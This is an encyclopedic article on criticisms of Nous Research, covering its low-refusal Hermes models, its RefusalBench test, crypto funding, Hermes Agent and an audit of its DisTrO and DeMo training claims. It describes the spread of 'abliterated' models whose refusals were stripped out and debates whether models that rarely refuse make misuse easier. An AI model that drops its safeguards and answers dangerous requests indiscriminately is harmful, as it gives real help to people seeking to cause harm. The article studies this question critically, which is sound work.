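# Criticisms of Nous Research: misuse risk, crypto ties and decentralized-training claims

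## What Nous Research makes and why it is criticised

Nous Research is an American artificial intelligence company. It makes a family of open language models called Hermes, a system for training models on distant computers connected over the ordinary internet, and Hermes Agent, a popular program that carries out tasks for users. Critics fault the company for releasing models that rarely refuse requests and are therefore easy to misuse, for the crypto money behind its valuation, and for early claims about internet training that went beyond the evidence.

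### History and founders

Nous Research began in 2022 as a group of volunteers who met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter, according to co-founder Karan Malhotra in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* (Schwartz, 2025). They experimented with other companies' published language models, such as Meta's Llama, and released their own versions under the name Hermes, which became popular among users of open models. They also wrote research papers. One method from this period, YaRN, lets an open model take in longer texts with less computation, and Schwartz notes that Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have cited the group's work on extending how much a model can hold in memory.

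The volunteers became a company in 2023, according to later reports. The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026) names four founders: Jeffrey Quesnelle, Karan Malhotra, Shivani Mitra and Ryan Teknium, who usually goes by Teknium online. Quesnelle, the chief technology officer, had worked in crypto before. *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, states that he worked as lead engineer at Eden Network, a blockchain infrastructure firm, and as director of software development at a maker of test tools for vehicle electronics.

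Malhotra called the founding team "crypto native", but also told Schwartz that they had hesitated to add a blockchain until their research on distributed training gave them a use for one. The order of events fits that account, since the Hermes models came before the blockchain network. So Nous Research is not a crypto venture that took up AI because it was fashionable.

Nous Research is a small company. Schwartz put its staff at twenty-odd in April 2025, and an undated jobs-board entry, Solana's *Nous Research*, gives a range of 11 to 50. Its early backers came mostly from crypto. *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) reported that the latest round, $90 million in October 2026, also brought in Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft's venture fund. Dillon Rolnick is now chief executive.

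### The Hermes models

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The best-known commercial models stay on their developers' servers. Customers send text in and get text back, and the developer can watch for abuse, change the model or close an account. A developer who publishes the weights gives up those controls, because anyone can download an "open weights" model, run it in private and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies.

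Training a large model from scratch costs far more than a lab of twenty people can usually spend. Nous Research has mostly fine-tuned other developers' open models instead, which means training them further on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples. The company's release list, on the page Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, includes versions of Hermes built on Meta's Llama 2, the Chinese model Yi and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A more recent version, Hermes 4.3, is built on a 36-billion-parameter model by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. By the company's count, people have downloaded Hermes models more than 50 million times.

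Fine-tuning also determines much of how a model responds to users. Developers typically train the model on many example requests paired with the answers they want. For requests they consider harmful, the answer they want is a refusal, perhaps with an explanation. A "base" model has had little or no training of this kind. Whoever fine-tunes it chooses the examples, and so largely decides how often the finished model will refuse.

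Nous Research has chosen to make models that refuse few requests. Rolnick wrote, in the note that Dina quotes, that the company began by fine-tuning Llama models to follow each user's views. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes the model as "neutrally-aligned" and reports a record score on RefusalBench, the company's own test of how often a model answers requests that other models commonly refuse. The venture capital firm a16z, which had Quesnelle and his colleague Bowen Peng on its podcast in 2024, called the Hermes models "guardrail-free".

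"Neutral" can mean that a model doesn't lecture its users or press its maker's opinions on them, which many people who worry about misuse would welcome. It can also mean that the model treats harmless and dangerous requests alike. A low refusal rate could reflect either property or both, and an overall score doesn't show which.

The company defends its approach with an argument about who should control AI. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, quotes a summary of an interview in which Quesnelle argued that a tiny elite controlling what billions of people see and hear is a greater danger than a rogue superintelligence. On this view, users should set a model's values, either through further training or through the system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model reads before a conversation starts. People who hold this view will see refusals built in by a distant company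 as part of that danger.

### Training over the internet

Nous Research builds on other people's models, so it depends on those people continuing to publish them. In the podcast episode *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024), Quesnelle gave this dependence as the reason for the company's second line of work. The team started from the question "What if we don't get Llama 4?" If Meta stopped releasing its models, he said, the closed developers would go on improving and the open-source community would be "dead in the water". Nous Research could not build its own Llama 4 because it did not have 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that large developers were then using. It did have a community of enthusiasts who would lend their graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) if there were a way to combine them. Only the internet connected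 those people, so the method had to work over the internet.

Meta did release Llama 4 in April 2025, but Nous still depends on other companies' decisions to publish their models. Hermes 4.3 is built on a model from ByteDance, as the earlier versions were built on Meta's.

The technical obstacle is the amount of data the processors must exchange. When many processors train one model, each typically holds a copy of the model and works through a different batch of text. From its batch, each processor computes a gradient, a set of numbers as large as the model itself that is used to adjust every parameter. The processors must combine their gradients before updating their copies, or the copies will diverge. The standard operation for this is called all-reduce, and it happens at every training step.

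This normally keeps training inside a single building, as a rough calculation shows. Nous Research's first public test used a model with 15 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, one gradient comes to 30 gigabytes, which would take 40 minutes to send over a good home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second. The test ran for more than 11,000 steps, so at that rate the uploads alone would have taken about ten months. Data centres avoid the problem with special cabling between the machines, which is expensive and doesn't stretch across a continent.

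In August 2024 Nous Research announced DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet), a family of methods for training with far less data sent between processors. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, a later and undated post, gives the reduction as 1,000 to 10,000 times per step. At the lower figure, the 40-minute upload would take 2.4 seconds. According to the same post, DisTrO grew out of a published algorithm called DeMo. Peng, the company's chief scientist, wrote the DeMo paper with Quesnelle and Diederik Kingma, a member of OpenAI's founding team. Kingma's name gave the work more credibility than a young company's announcement would have had by itself.

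Psyche is the network that uses DisTrO. *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, a post by partner firm LambdaClass, describes a system in which people help train a model on their idle machines, including gaming PCs. But Nous Research planned to screen participants at first, and according to Schwartz, only those with access to data centres could join initially. The company used Psyche for the later training of Hermes 4.3 and trained a second copy conventionally for comparison.

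Psyche relies on the Solana blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies so that no single operator controls it. A program on the blockchain tracks the state of the training run, while the machines training the model send gradients directly to each other.

A crypto token is a unit of value recorded on a ledger of this kind. Holders can transfer it and usually trade it, and a project can issue its own token to pay contributors. A project can also sell investors a claim on tokens that do not exist yet. The price of that claim implies a value for the whole planned supply, called the "token valuation". This differs from the value of the company's shares, because a token need not give its holder a claim on the company's profits.

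Malhotra gave Schwartz two reasons for using a blockchain in a network for training AI. Payment would lead people to offer their idle machines "less as a donation but more as a transaction". A blockchain would also help keep out participants who might poison the model with bad data, since blockchains are built to keep working when some of the computers involved are faulty or dishonest. The first reason makes sense, though ordinary money would also work for paying people. The second is weaker. A blockchain can get many computers to agree on what a participant submitted, but a further check is needed to tell whether the submission was any good. Schwartz reported doubts about whether the method could fully prevent poisoning and stay as efficient as a single data centre. In April 2025 the company had not yet decided whether to pay contributors in its own token or in Solana's existing currency.

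### Hermes Agent

The company's best-known product is now Hermes Agent, released in February 2026, a few weeks after a similar program, OpenClaw, went viral. An "agent" is software that uses a language model to work out how to achieve a user's goal, then acts on it by searching the web, running code or operating other programs. The product page, *Hermes Agent*, lists a memory that persists between sessions, scheduled jobs that run unattended, and the ability to hand parts of a task to subordinate agents. Users can message it through Telegram, Slack, WhatsApp or email. When it solves a problem, it can store the solution as a reusable "skill".

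The program is free under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the code. Nous Research earns money from it through Nous Portal, a subscription service that gives the agent access to more than 300 models from many developers. The Block reported prices from $20 to $200 a month for the cloud version.

Hermes Agent shares a name with the Hermes models, but it can also run on other companies' models, in which case users get that model's refusals. The complaint that Hermes models refuse too little therefore does not automatically apply to the agent. The agent's popularity is also weak evidence of how many people use the Hermes models.

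The agent is popular. Nous Research told the press in October 2026 that people had cloned (copied) it more than 24 million times, and estimated that it accounts for about 2.5% of all the tokens that AI models process worldwide. Tokens here are fragments of words, not crypto tokens. Neither number shows how many people use the agent. One person can clone a program many times, automated systems do so routinely, and the 2.5% is an internal estimate. Figures from other sources also suggest that the agent is popular. It had roughly 214,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on GitHub in July. On 9 May it ranked first by daily use, with 271 billion tokens, on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models.

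Hermes Agent has changed how Nous Research presents itself. On its front page, the company describes itself as the creator of Hermes Agent and lists its main research areas as agents, model architecture, data synthesis, fine-tuning and reasoning, without mentioning distributed training. Its published product list still includes Psyche, alongside the Hermes models, Nous Portal and Forge, a paid service for reasoning tasks. The $90 million will fund a business edition of the agent.

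### The three criticisms

Critics concerned about misuse argue that open models which seldom refuse give harmful help to people who would otherwise have gone without it, and that nobody can withdraw the models after release. Refusal rates are relevant but inconclusive, because they measure how often a model answers, not how much harm results. Evidence of marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools and models already allow, is more informative. This includes evidence of how capable the Hermes models are at dangerous tasks and how easily someone could remove the refusals from a different open model.

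The financial criticism is that a $1 billion token valuation reflected enthusiasm for crypto and AI more than anything the company had built. Schwartz reported the valuation in April 2025, citing an unnamed source. Malhotra conceded to Schwartz that AI researchers distrust crypto largely because it leaves "a lot of room for grift". The relevant facts are the terms of the funding rounds, whether the token exists, and who trains models on Psyche.

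The third criticism is about Nous Research's claims for DisTrO. The company announced the method with a preliminary report that claimed an 857-fold cut in the data sent between processors. It spoke of training large models over home connections, although it had tested the method only on a small one. Some readers were cautious from the start. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, thought that thousands of home users might one day train a model together, but only "If DisTrO works as advertised". This criticism is the easiest of the three to check because it depends on measurements: what the first experiments covered, what the later, larger runs achieved, and whether anyone outside the company has obtained the same results.

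## Do models that rarely refuse make misuse easier?

Nous Research advertises how seldom its models refuse requests. When it released Hermes 3 in August 2024, it called the model "unlocked, uncensored and highly steerable". A year later it presented Hermes 4 as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". "Uncensored" is an overstatement, since Hermes 4 still refused a large share of the requests in the company's own test. But the models do refuse far less than most, as the company intended.

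### How Hermes came to refuse less

Nous Research lowered refusals through its choice of training examples. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes a training set of about 390 million tokens, from which the company had removed refusals and badly formatted answers. The remaining examples taught the model to follow its instructions exactly, within whatever worldview the system prompt set out. For Hermes 4, the company kept much of this material and added far more, bringing the total to about 5 million examples.

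Teknium and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that a language model has little power to act until people build applications around it, so guardrails belong in the applications. Putting them in the model, they argued, closes off lines of thought in advance, and for Hermes "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime". The argument is strong when a business builds a product for the public, because it can add filters that its customers can't remove, but weak when the person building the application is the one who wants to misuse it.

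### RefusalBench

The company introduced RefusalBench with Hermes 4 in August 2025. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) identified 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse and wrote 166 prompts by hand to cover them. They ran the test five times for each model and averaged the results, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to classify which answers were refusals.

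A model earns credit for answering in most categories, but for refusing in three: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. So Nous Research does not think a model should answer everything, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier argument that guardrails belong outside the model.

In 2025 tests, Hermes 4 405B, the largest version, scored 57.1% in its reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The 70B version scored 59.5%. Among the commercial models, xAI's Grok 4 came closest at 51.3%, while GPT-4o scored 17.7%, Claude Sonnet 4 17.0% and Claude Opus 4.1 15.4%. Llama 3.1 405B, which Hermes 4 405B is built on, scored 21.7%.

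Nous Research often presents the score as the percentage of questions answered, which is not quite right because three reversed categories reward refusals. If every category has the same number of prompts, those three contain about 16 of the 166. A score of 57.1% could then mean that the model answered anywhere from 53% to 63% of the other prompts, depending on how many of those 16 it refused. Either way, it left roughly four in ten unanswered. With reasoning off, the 405B model's score fell to 43.2%, and the 14B version's fell from 74.3% to 39.9% with the same weights and prompts.

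Hermes 4.3 was out by early December 2025, when Mammoth Times (2025) carried an item about it. A copy of the company's model card on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists scores of 74.6% with reasoning off and 72.3% with reasoning on. The company compared this with a "previous best" of 59.5%, for Hermes 4 70B. But it had already reported 74.3% for Hermes 4 14B, so the record rose by 0.3 points rather than 15. With only 166 prompts, the standard error on a score near 74% is over three points, so a 0.3-point difference is not meaningful. The gap of about 40 points between Hermes 4 and GPT-4o is much too large to be explained by chance.

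Some users find even these models too restrictive. In a public discussion of the 14B version, one complained that it had refused most of a set of 6,000 toxic prompts, and accused the company of grading its own model. Someone replied that the automatic judge the user had relied on was to blame. Such results depend on who picks the prompts and what judges the answers. Nous Research did publish the full set of answers and scores for Hermes 4.3, so anyone who distrusts the grading can redo it.

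### What the score leaves out

The judge in RefusalBench only checks whether an answer is a refusal, so a confident, useless answer scores the same as a correct one. Hermes 4.3 has the company's highest RefusalBench score, but on SimpleQA, a test of short, difficult factual questions, it got 6.0% right, against 17.9% for Hermes 4 70B. It did much better on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, with 65.5%. So the model can reason about science but recalls few obscure facts, and it will attempt many questions that it can't answer reliably.

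The score also can't distinguish good judgement from a general readiness to answer. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, built a separate test with the same name, made up of prompts about biological research. Their main measure is a statistic called Youden's J:

J = (share of dangerous requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused)

J is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A perfect model has a J of 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing has a J of 0. In the online results for *RefusalBench*, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous requests. Among those nine, Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless requests and Kimi K2.6 refused 91%, so J is at least 0.92 for Grok and at most 0.09 for Kimi. J can't be calculated from Nous Research's test, because all its prompts come from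 categories that other models tend to refuse. Two models could both score 57% on it, one by answering the harmless requests and the other by answering at random.

### The case against open models that comply

Critics usually write about open models as a class, and their general argument applies to Hermes too. No prominent critic appears to have made a detailed misuse case against Hermes by name, although VentureBeat ended a largely admiring report on Hermes 4 by suggesting that an AI willing to say yes might be more dangerous than one that refuses.

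The argument that these models make misuse easier starts from the fact that nobody can recall published weights, a point the AI safety group FAR.AI stressed in *Illusory Safety* (2025). Copies also accumulate quickly, with Hugging Face counting about 196,000 downloads of Hermes 4 14B in one month in mid-2026.

Hermes answers many requests that other models refuse, so its users don't need the skill to alter a model or the patience to trick one. When it runs on a private machine, no provider will notice a user who keeps asking about nerve agents. If some would-be wrongdoers give up when a model refuses, a model that doesn't refuse will give help to people who would otherwise have gone without it.

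George Kurtz, chief executive of the security firm CrowdStrike, made a version of this argument in November 2026, warning that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). In a commentary on terrorist misuse that July, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, complained that developers measure safety privately, by standards they set themselves, and need not publish the results. Nous Research did publish its results, but it set its own standard, which mostly rewards models for answering.

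The argument's weakest assumption is that the answers help people cause harm. A refusal prevents harm only if the help would have been good enough to use and the person can't easily get it elsewhere.

### Would the help exist anyway?

The Hermes 3 and 4 models all started from weights that other companies had already published. Nous Research made those models more willing to answer, but figures from Teknium and colleagues cast doubt on whether it also made them more capable. All the figures are for reasoning mode, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

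| Model | RefusalBench | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 | 70.6 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 78.1 | 71.8 |
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 | 60.2 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.2 | 62.0 | 61.2 |

Hermes 4 14B and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B share a base model, but the Hermes version refuses much less often and is clearly worse at programming. The large Hermes model is less capable than DeepSeek R1, which anyone could also download in 2025, so a skilled attacker already had a better free tool. However, R1 refused far more often by default. Someone who couldn't get past its refusals might well have found Hermes more useful, because it was fairly capable and fairly likely to comply.

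But other people publish copies of open models with the refusals removed, which users call "abliterated". Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with that tag or a similar one in July 2026. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, had earlier collected records of 8,608 models that people had apparently modified to weaken their safeguards. In tests on a sample, the modified models complied with unsafe prompts far more often than the originals, and many can run on a home computer. Nous Research claims the RefusalBench record only among "non-abliterated" models. Withdrawing Hermes would therefore have hindered a determined person very little.

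This reply is weaker for casual users, who are more likely to try a known company's product than an anonymous upload. Every publisher of such a model can also make the same reply by pointing to the others. The reply may not hold for the next model, and the 2025 figures for Hermes 4 can't settle whether it will. Nous Research's models get most of their capability from the open models they are built on, so the same fine-tuning on a much stronger base would produce a much more dangerous model.

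### User control and concentrated power

Nous Research's fullest defence is *Open Source AI Ethics*, an undated essay written before the US election of November 2024. It includes the marginal-risk argument that search engines and books already contain dangerous knowledge, and that language models will not create bioterrorists, just as celebrity cookbooks have not created great chefs.

The cookbook comparison works well where practical skill is the hard part, since nobody learns to handle a pathogen safely from a recipe. But unlike a cookbook, a language model can answer a reader who asks what went wrong at step four. The comparison is also weaker for fraud, harassment and propaganda, where the text is itself the product. A scammer who already knows what a scam letter looks like can use a model to save the labour of writing a thousand of them in good Portuguese, so it hardly matters whether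 the model's knowledge is available in books.

The rest of the essay is mostly about power. Nous Research asks readers on the left and the right to imagine their opponents in charge of licensing AI. It adds that closed companies leak anyway, citing a leaked model from the French developer Mistral. Quesnelle's case for letting users set a model's values rests on the same worry about power. On Real Vision, a finance podcast, he talked about stopping nation-states from controlling AI through a select few companies. VentureBeat quoted a more practical reason from Tommy Shaughnessy, a venture capitalist who has invested in Nous Research. He called disclaimers and excessive caution "annoying as hell" and said an open model that refuses everything is pointless.

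Most of this is an argument for open weights, which don't require a low refusal rate. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B refused most RefusalBench prompts, but users could still inspect it, run it privately and retrain it. A model that rarely refuses extends that control to people who don't know how to retrain one, which is a real benefit because not all refusals prevent harm.

In November 2026 Nous Research released its newest model, Arete-27B, a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The company had found that the original refused or deflected politically sensitive questions, or answered them in the Chinese government's terms. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) reports that retraining cut the share of answers adopting the state's account from 22% to 0.9% on a test of 803 prompts. Few people who worry about misuse would want the old refusals back. But the stated aim was to "reinforce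 Western values", so the company chose the model's values and "neutral" no longer describes it accurately. The test prompts cover subjects such as free expression, surveillance and democracy, so the results don't show how Arete handles requests for dangerous help.

Someone can share the worry about concentrated power and still want limits. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, also objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work at the frontier. He proposes a well-resourced research commons and explicitly rejects "openness at all costs". If concentrated power is the greater danger, accepting some additional misuse may be justified. Nous Research's essay treats that additional misuse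 as close to zero, which the evidence supports better for expert attackers than for scammers.

### The company's own service

Nous Research also runs models for customers through a chat site and a paid interface for developers, where its rules are much like those of other AI companies. Its *Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using the service to commit crimes, produce content that exploits minors or promotes terrorism, or direct an agent towards malicious or deceptive behaviour. The company can suspend an account immediately and without notice if it reasonably believes that someone is breaking these rules, but it accepts no duty to screen or monitor what customers submit.

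Nous Research does, however, have the means to look for misuse. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) allows it to collect prompts and outputs, and to use personal information to prevent illegal activity and breaches of its terms. Customers can turn on a Privacy Mode that stops the company from storing their prompts, but the policy makes an exception for detecting and investigating abuse.

Nous Research has the right to intervene in its hosted service, so the objection that no operator is watching fails there, though this right doesn't show how often the company intervenes. The objection holds for downloaded weights, because a customer banned for misuse can download the same Hermes model and continue in private.

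Nous Research offers Hermes Agent as self-hosted software, so both refusals and monitoring depend on the model the user connects. Users can also switch models, a feature Malhotra discussed with Yang (2026) in *Hermes Co-Founder on Building an AI Agent That Improves Itself*. The provider of a commercial model can watch for abuse, but someone who connects the agent to a Hermes model on the same computer gets fewer refusals and no outside monitoring. Failing to refuse a harmful request can also do more damage with an agent than with a chat model, because an agent can run code and send messages as well as write text. The Nous Research terms make customers responsible for configuring and monitoring the agents they deploy.

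### Documented harm and independent tests

No known news report traces a crime or an injury to a Hermes model. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who misuse a model on their own computers have no reason to name it, and investigators may never learn which model wrote a given message. It does suggest that Hermes hasn't caused a large and distinctive harm, which would probably have been reported after so many downloads.

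Independent safety tests would be more informative, and outside groups do run them on open models. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, scored a sample of open models on their guardrails against antisemitic and dangerous content. Microsoft's Phi-4 came first with 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 came last with 57. No outside group appears to have published a comparable test of Hermes 4 or 4.3, so the main public figures on their refusals come from Nous itself. Measuring how much Hermes adds to existing misuse risk would take a different experiment, in which some participants attempt a safe stand-in for a dangerous task with Hermes and others use a search engine and an ordinary open model.

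## What DisTrO claimed and what was measured

Nous Research published its first evidence for training models over the internet in August 2024, in a short paper that did not disclose the method. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) described one experiment in detail. The result was impressive, but the paper's abstract claimed a reduction in communication more than ten times larger than the experiment showed.

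### The first experiment

The team trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter language model twice, each time on about 105 billion tokens of text in 25,000 steps on 32 H100 processors. The first run used all-reduce with AdamW, a standard optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes). For the second, the team switched off all-reduce and replaced AdamW with its own DisTrO-AdamW.

| | AdamW with all-reduce | DisTrO-AdamW |
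|---|---|---|
| Data received per processor per step | 74.4 GB | 86.8 MB |
| Final loss | 2.449 | 2.373 |
| Training time | 17.1 hours | 19.8 hours |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The DisTrO model also scored higher on five of six standard benchmarks. It took 16% longer to train on the same number of chips, but it performed at least as well and exchanged far less data.

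However, the team ran AdamW at only one setting. A badly chosen learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, can worsen a model's results, so DisTrO's lower loss might partly reflect a poorly tuned AdamW baseline. As a check, the team compared its models with TinyLlama, a similar public model, at the same point in training. TinyLlama scored about as well as the AdamW model, so the baseline was at least normal. The team ran each method only once, so the small differences could also be due to chance.

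### "Four to five orders of magnitude"

The reduction from 74.4 GB to 86.8 MB is 857-fold, a little under three orders of magnitude. The abstract claims a reduction of "four to five orders of magnitude", or 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold, and the introduction applies this to both pre-training and fine-tuning.

Peng and colleagues wrote that preliminary tests indicated savings above 857-fold, at 1,000-fold to 3,000-fold for pre-training and up to 10,000-fold for fine-tuning, but they gave no set-up or results for those tests. Even if these figures are right, only the best fine-tuning case reaches the bottom of the range in the abstract.

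The company's project page gave a lower figure, "three to four orders of magnitude". Willison quoted it on 27 August 2024, the day after the launch, so Nous Research was publishing two different figures at once. A copy of the page from December in Ecosyste.ms' *Distributed Training Over-The-Internet* still has the lower one.

Journalists mostly repeated the higher figure. The Decoder's *New DisTrO training method could democratize AI training of large language models* opened with "up to 10,000 times" and put the claim of four to five orders of magnitude beside the 857-fold result without noting the mismatch. VentureBeat wrote that people could now train powerful models over consumer connections, but also reported that the company had not fully revealed the method. A month later, a16z wrote in its description of the podcast episode by Peng and colleagues that DisTrO "demonstrates it's possible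 to train AI models across the public internet".

The team qualified its claims elsewhere in the paper. In the introduction, it said that it did not fully understand why DisTrO worked. It also did not know whether the bandwidth reduction would grow or shrink with larger models. It guessed that the reduction would grow, because models of 50 million and 300 million parameters had trained less well. It called its predictions about future uses "largely aspirational".

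Few people voiced doubts by name in 2024. Willison's "if" was one, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expressed another that September, writing in issue 384 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that DisTrO "could be a big deal, or could be a nothingburger". Neither made a technical objection, and Nous Research does not appear to have replied to either. The mismatch between 857 and 10,000 is plain from the company's own paper, but no named critic seems to have raised it at the time.

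### Home connections

The team calculated how long the transfers would take over home connections but did not measure training over them. At 100 megabits a second, downloading 86.8 MB takes 6.94 seconds, and at 10 megabits a second, uploading 2.8 MB takes 2.24 seconds. In the actual experiment, a whole step took 2.85 seconds on average, so the processors must have had much faster links.

If the calculation is right, the downloads would add about 48 hours to a 20-hour run. Training a model of this size in under three days over home connections would still be remarkable. But the calculation assumes that central servers pass each participant's 2.8 MB message to everyone else. Without them, each participant would have to upload 31 copies, which would take 69 seconds a step, or about 20 days over the whole run.

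Home users would also need processors with enough memory, since each one in the experiment held the entire model. Ordinary AdamW training needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so a gaming card with 24 GB could train a model of about 1.5 billion parameters at most. The team acknowledged that older and consumer cards could not easily train larger models, and suggested combining DisTrO with methods that split a model between processors.

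### How large was the saving?

The 857-fold figure also depends on a baseline that transfers an unusually large amount of data. The following calculation uses the paper's numbers and the standard formula for all-reduce, and no named critic appears to have published it.

At two bytes per parameter, the gradient of a 1.2-billion-parameter model takes up 2.4 GB. The baseline of 74.4 GB is exactly 31 times that, as if each processor had received a full gradient from each of the other 31. Efficient systems do not work that way. In a "ring" all-reduce, the processors pass pieces of the gradient around a circle. On the first trip, each processor adds its own numbers to the pieces, and on the second, all of them collect the finished sums. With N processors, each one receives:

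data received = 2 × (N − 1)/N × size of the gradient

For 32 processors, this comes to about 4.7 GB. Compared with that, DisTrO's 86.8 MB is a 54-fold saving.

The 857-fold figure is still correct for the size of each message, since 2.4 GB is 857 times 2.8 MB. The reduction matters for home users, whose uploads are usually much slower than their downloads. At 10 megabits a second, ring all-reduce would need about an hour of uploading per step, while DisTrO with relay servers would need 2.24 seconds.

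Downloads are a bigger problem, because they grow with the number of participants. With 1,000 participants, each would receive 2.8 MB from 999 others, or 2.8 GB per step, which takes 224 seconds at 100 megabits a second. Ring all-reduce requires at most 4.8 GB, however many processors take part. DisTrO's advantage in downloads would therefore be less than twofold at 1,000 participants and would disappear at about 1,700. Servers could reduce the load by merging messages before passing them on, but in the paper's example they forward everything. The method as the paper describes it is therefore least suited to training by thousands of home users, the use that excited many readers.

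### How DeMo works

Nous Research first explained a method of this kind in December 2024, when Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma (2024), in *DeMo*, published the algorithm from which DisTrO grew, along with its code. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Each processor computes a gradient g from its own batch of text and adds it to its momentum m, a running total in which older gradients gradually fade: m ← βm + g. The fading rate β is slightly below 1. The processors do not combine their gradients first, as they would in ordinary training.
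2. The processor cuts the momentum into blocks, typically of 64 × 64 numbers, and applies a discrete cosine transform to each. This transform, which JPEG image compression also uses, rewrites a block as a sum of wave patterns. The hope is that a few patterns account for most of the block.
3. In each block, it picks the k patterns with the largest coefficients and sends only their positions and values. With k = 1, it sends one coefficient out of 4,096.
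4. It subtracts what it sent, q, from its own momentum: m ← m − q. The rest stays behind and builds up over later steps until it is large enough to send.
5. Every processor merges all the messages, reverses the transform to get a combined update Q, and adjusts the parameters x: x ← x − η × sign(Q). Here η is the learning rate, and taking the sign means that every parameter moves by the same amount, up or down.

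All the processors apply the same update, so their copies of the model stay identical even though their momentum differs. The fourth step keeps small signals from being permanently lost, which is the usual risk when processors send so little data.

In 2024 DeMo's design rested on three conjectures about how momentum behaves, and the paper says that "A large leap of faith was needed." The later version adds a proof that DeMo converges under standard assumptions, but this does not show that it learns as quickly as AdamW.

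### The peer-reviewed results

The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, published the expanded paper in 2026. *DeMo* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) claims a reduction of "up to two orders of magnitude" in its abstract, far below the four to five orders in the August 2024 abstract. It puts the largest saving at 85-fold, which matches the result for a 300-million-parameter model with k = 8.

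The detailed results include larger savings. The next table covers the model with about 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. HellaSwag tests common-sense sentence completion.

| Method | Data sent per step | Reduction | Final loss | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,416.6 MB | – | 2.73 | 0.43 |
| DeMo, k = 16 | 55.2 MB | 44-fold | 2.63 | 0.47 |
| DeMo, k = 4 | 13.8 MB | 175-fold | 2.67 | 0.45 |
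| DeMo, k = 2 | 6.9 MB | 351-fold | 2.71 | 0.44 |
| DeMo, k = 1 | 3.4 MB | about 700-fold | 2.76 | 0.41 |

With k = 2, DeMo sent 351 times less data than AdamW and matched or beat it on loss and all three benchmarks in the paper. With k = 1, it sent about 700 times less, with a slightly higher loss and a lower HellaSwag score. That reduction is close to the 857-fold cut in the DisTrO experiment, which used 2.8 MB messages, so it is believable that DisTrO cut message size that much with little or no harm to the model.

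But these runs used AdamW at its default settings, so it may have been undertuned, as in the first experiment. The authors tested this separately on a 300-million-parameter model, trying eight learning rates and five values of another setting. DeMo did worse than this tuned AdamW after the same number of steps. DeMo's apparent lead in the table may therefore come largely from an undertuned AdamW, and DisTrO's lower loss in 2024 may have the same explanation. In the paper's conclusion, the authors still describe DeMo as having "no noticeable slowdown in convergence", which is hard to reconcile with the tuned comparison.

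DeMo did better against other methods that save bandwidth. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, each worker trains alone for many steps before the workers synchronise. At similar levels of compression, models trained with DeMo predicted text more accurately than those trained with DiLoCo, and DeMo slightly beat PowerSGD, which compresses gradients in another way. These comparisons also used the 300-million-parameter model.

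The authors also acknowledge that downloads shrink less than uploads. In their example with eight workers and k = 32, each worker sends 128 times less data but receives only 16 times less, because it must collect messages from all eight. The factor of 128 appears to be based on coefficients, not bytes. In the 1-billion-parameter run, the same setting sent only about 22 times fewer megabytes than AdamW, because each coefficient is sent with its position.

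They reply that growing downloads affect every method that sends only the largest values, and that they designed DeMo mainly for "a small number of geographically distributed compute centers". Each centre would train in the ordinary way internally and act as one large worker. This use is reasonable and would spare companies the cost of special long-distance cabling, but it is very different from Quesnelle's original hope of combining enthusiasts' own graphics cards.

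### Independent tests

Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark independently tested DeMo. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called FlexDeMo, which splits a model between the processors inside each machine and compresses only the traffic between machines. The whole model therefore no longer has to fit on one processor.

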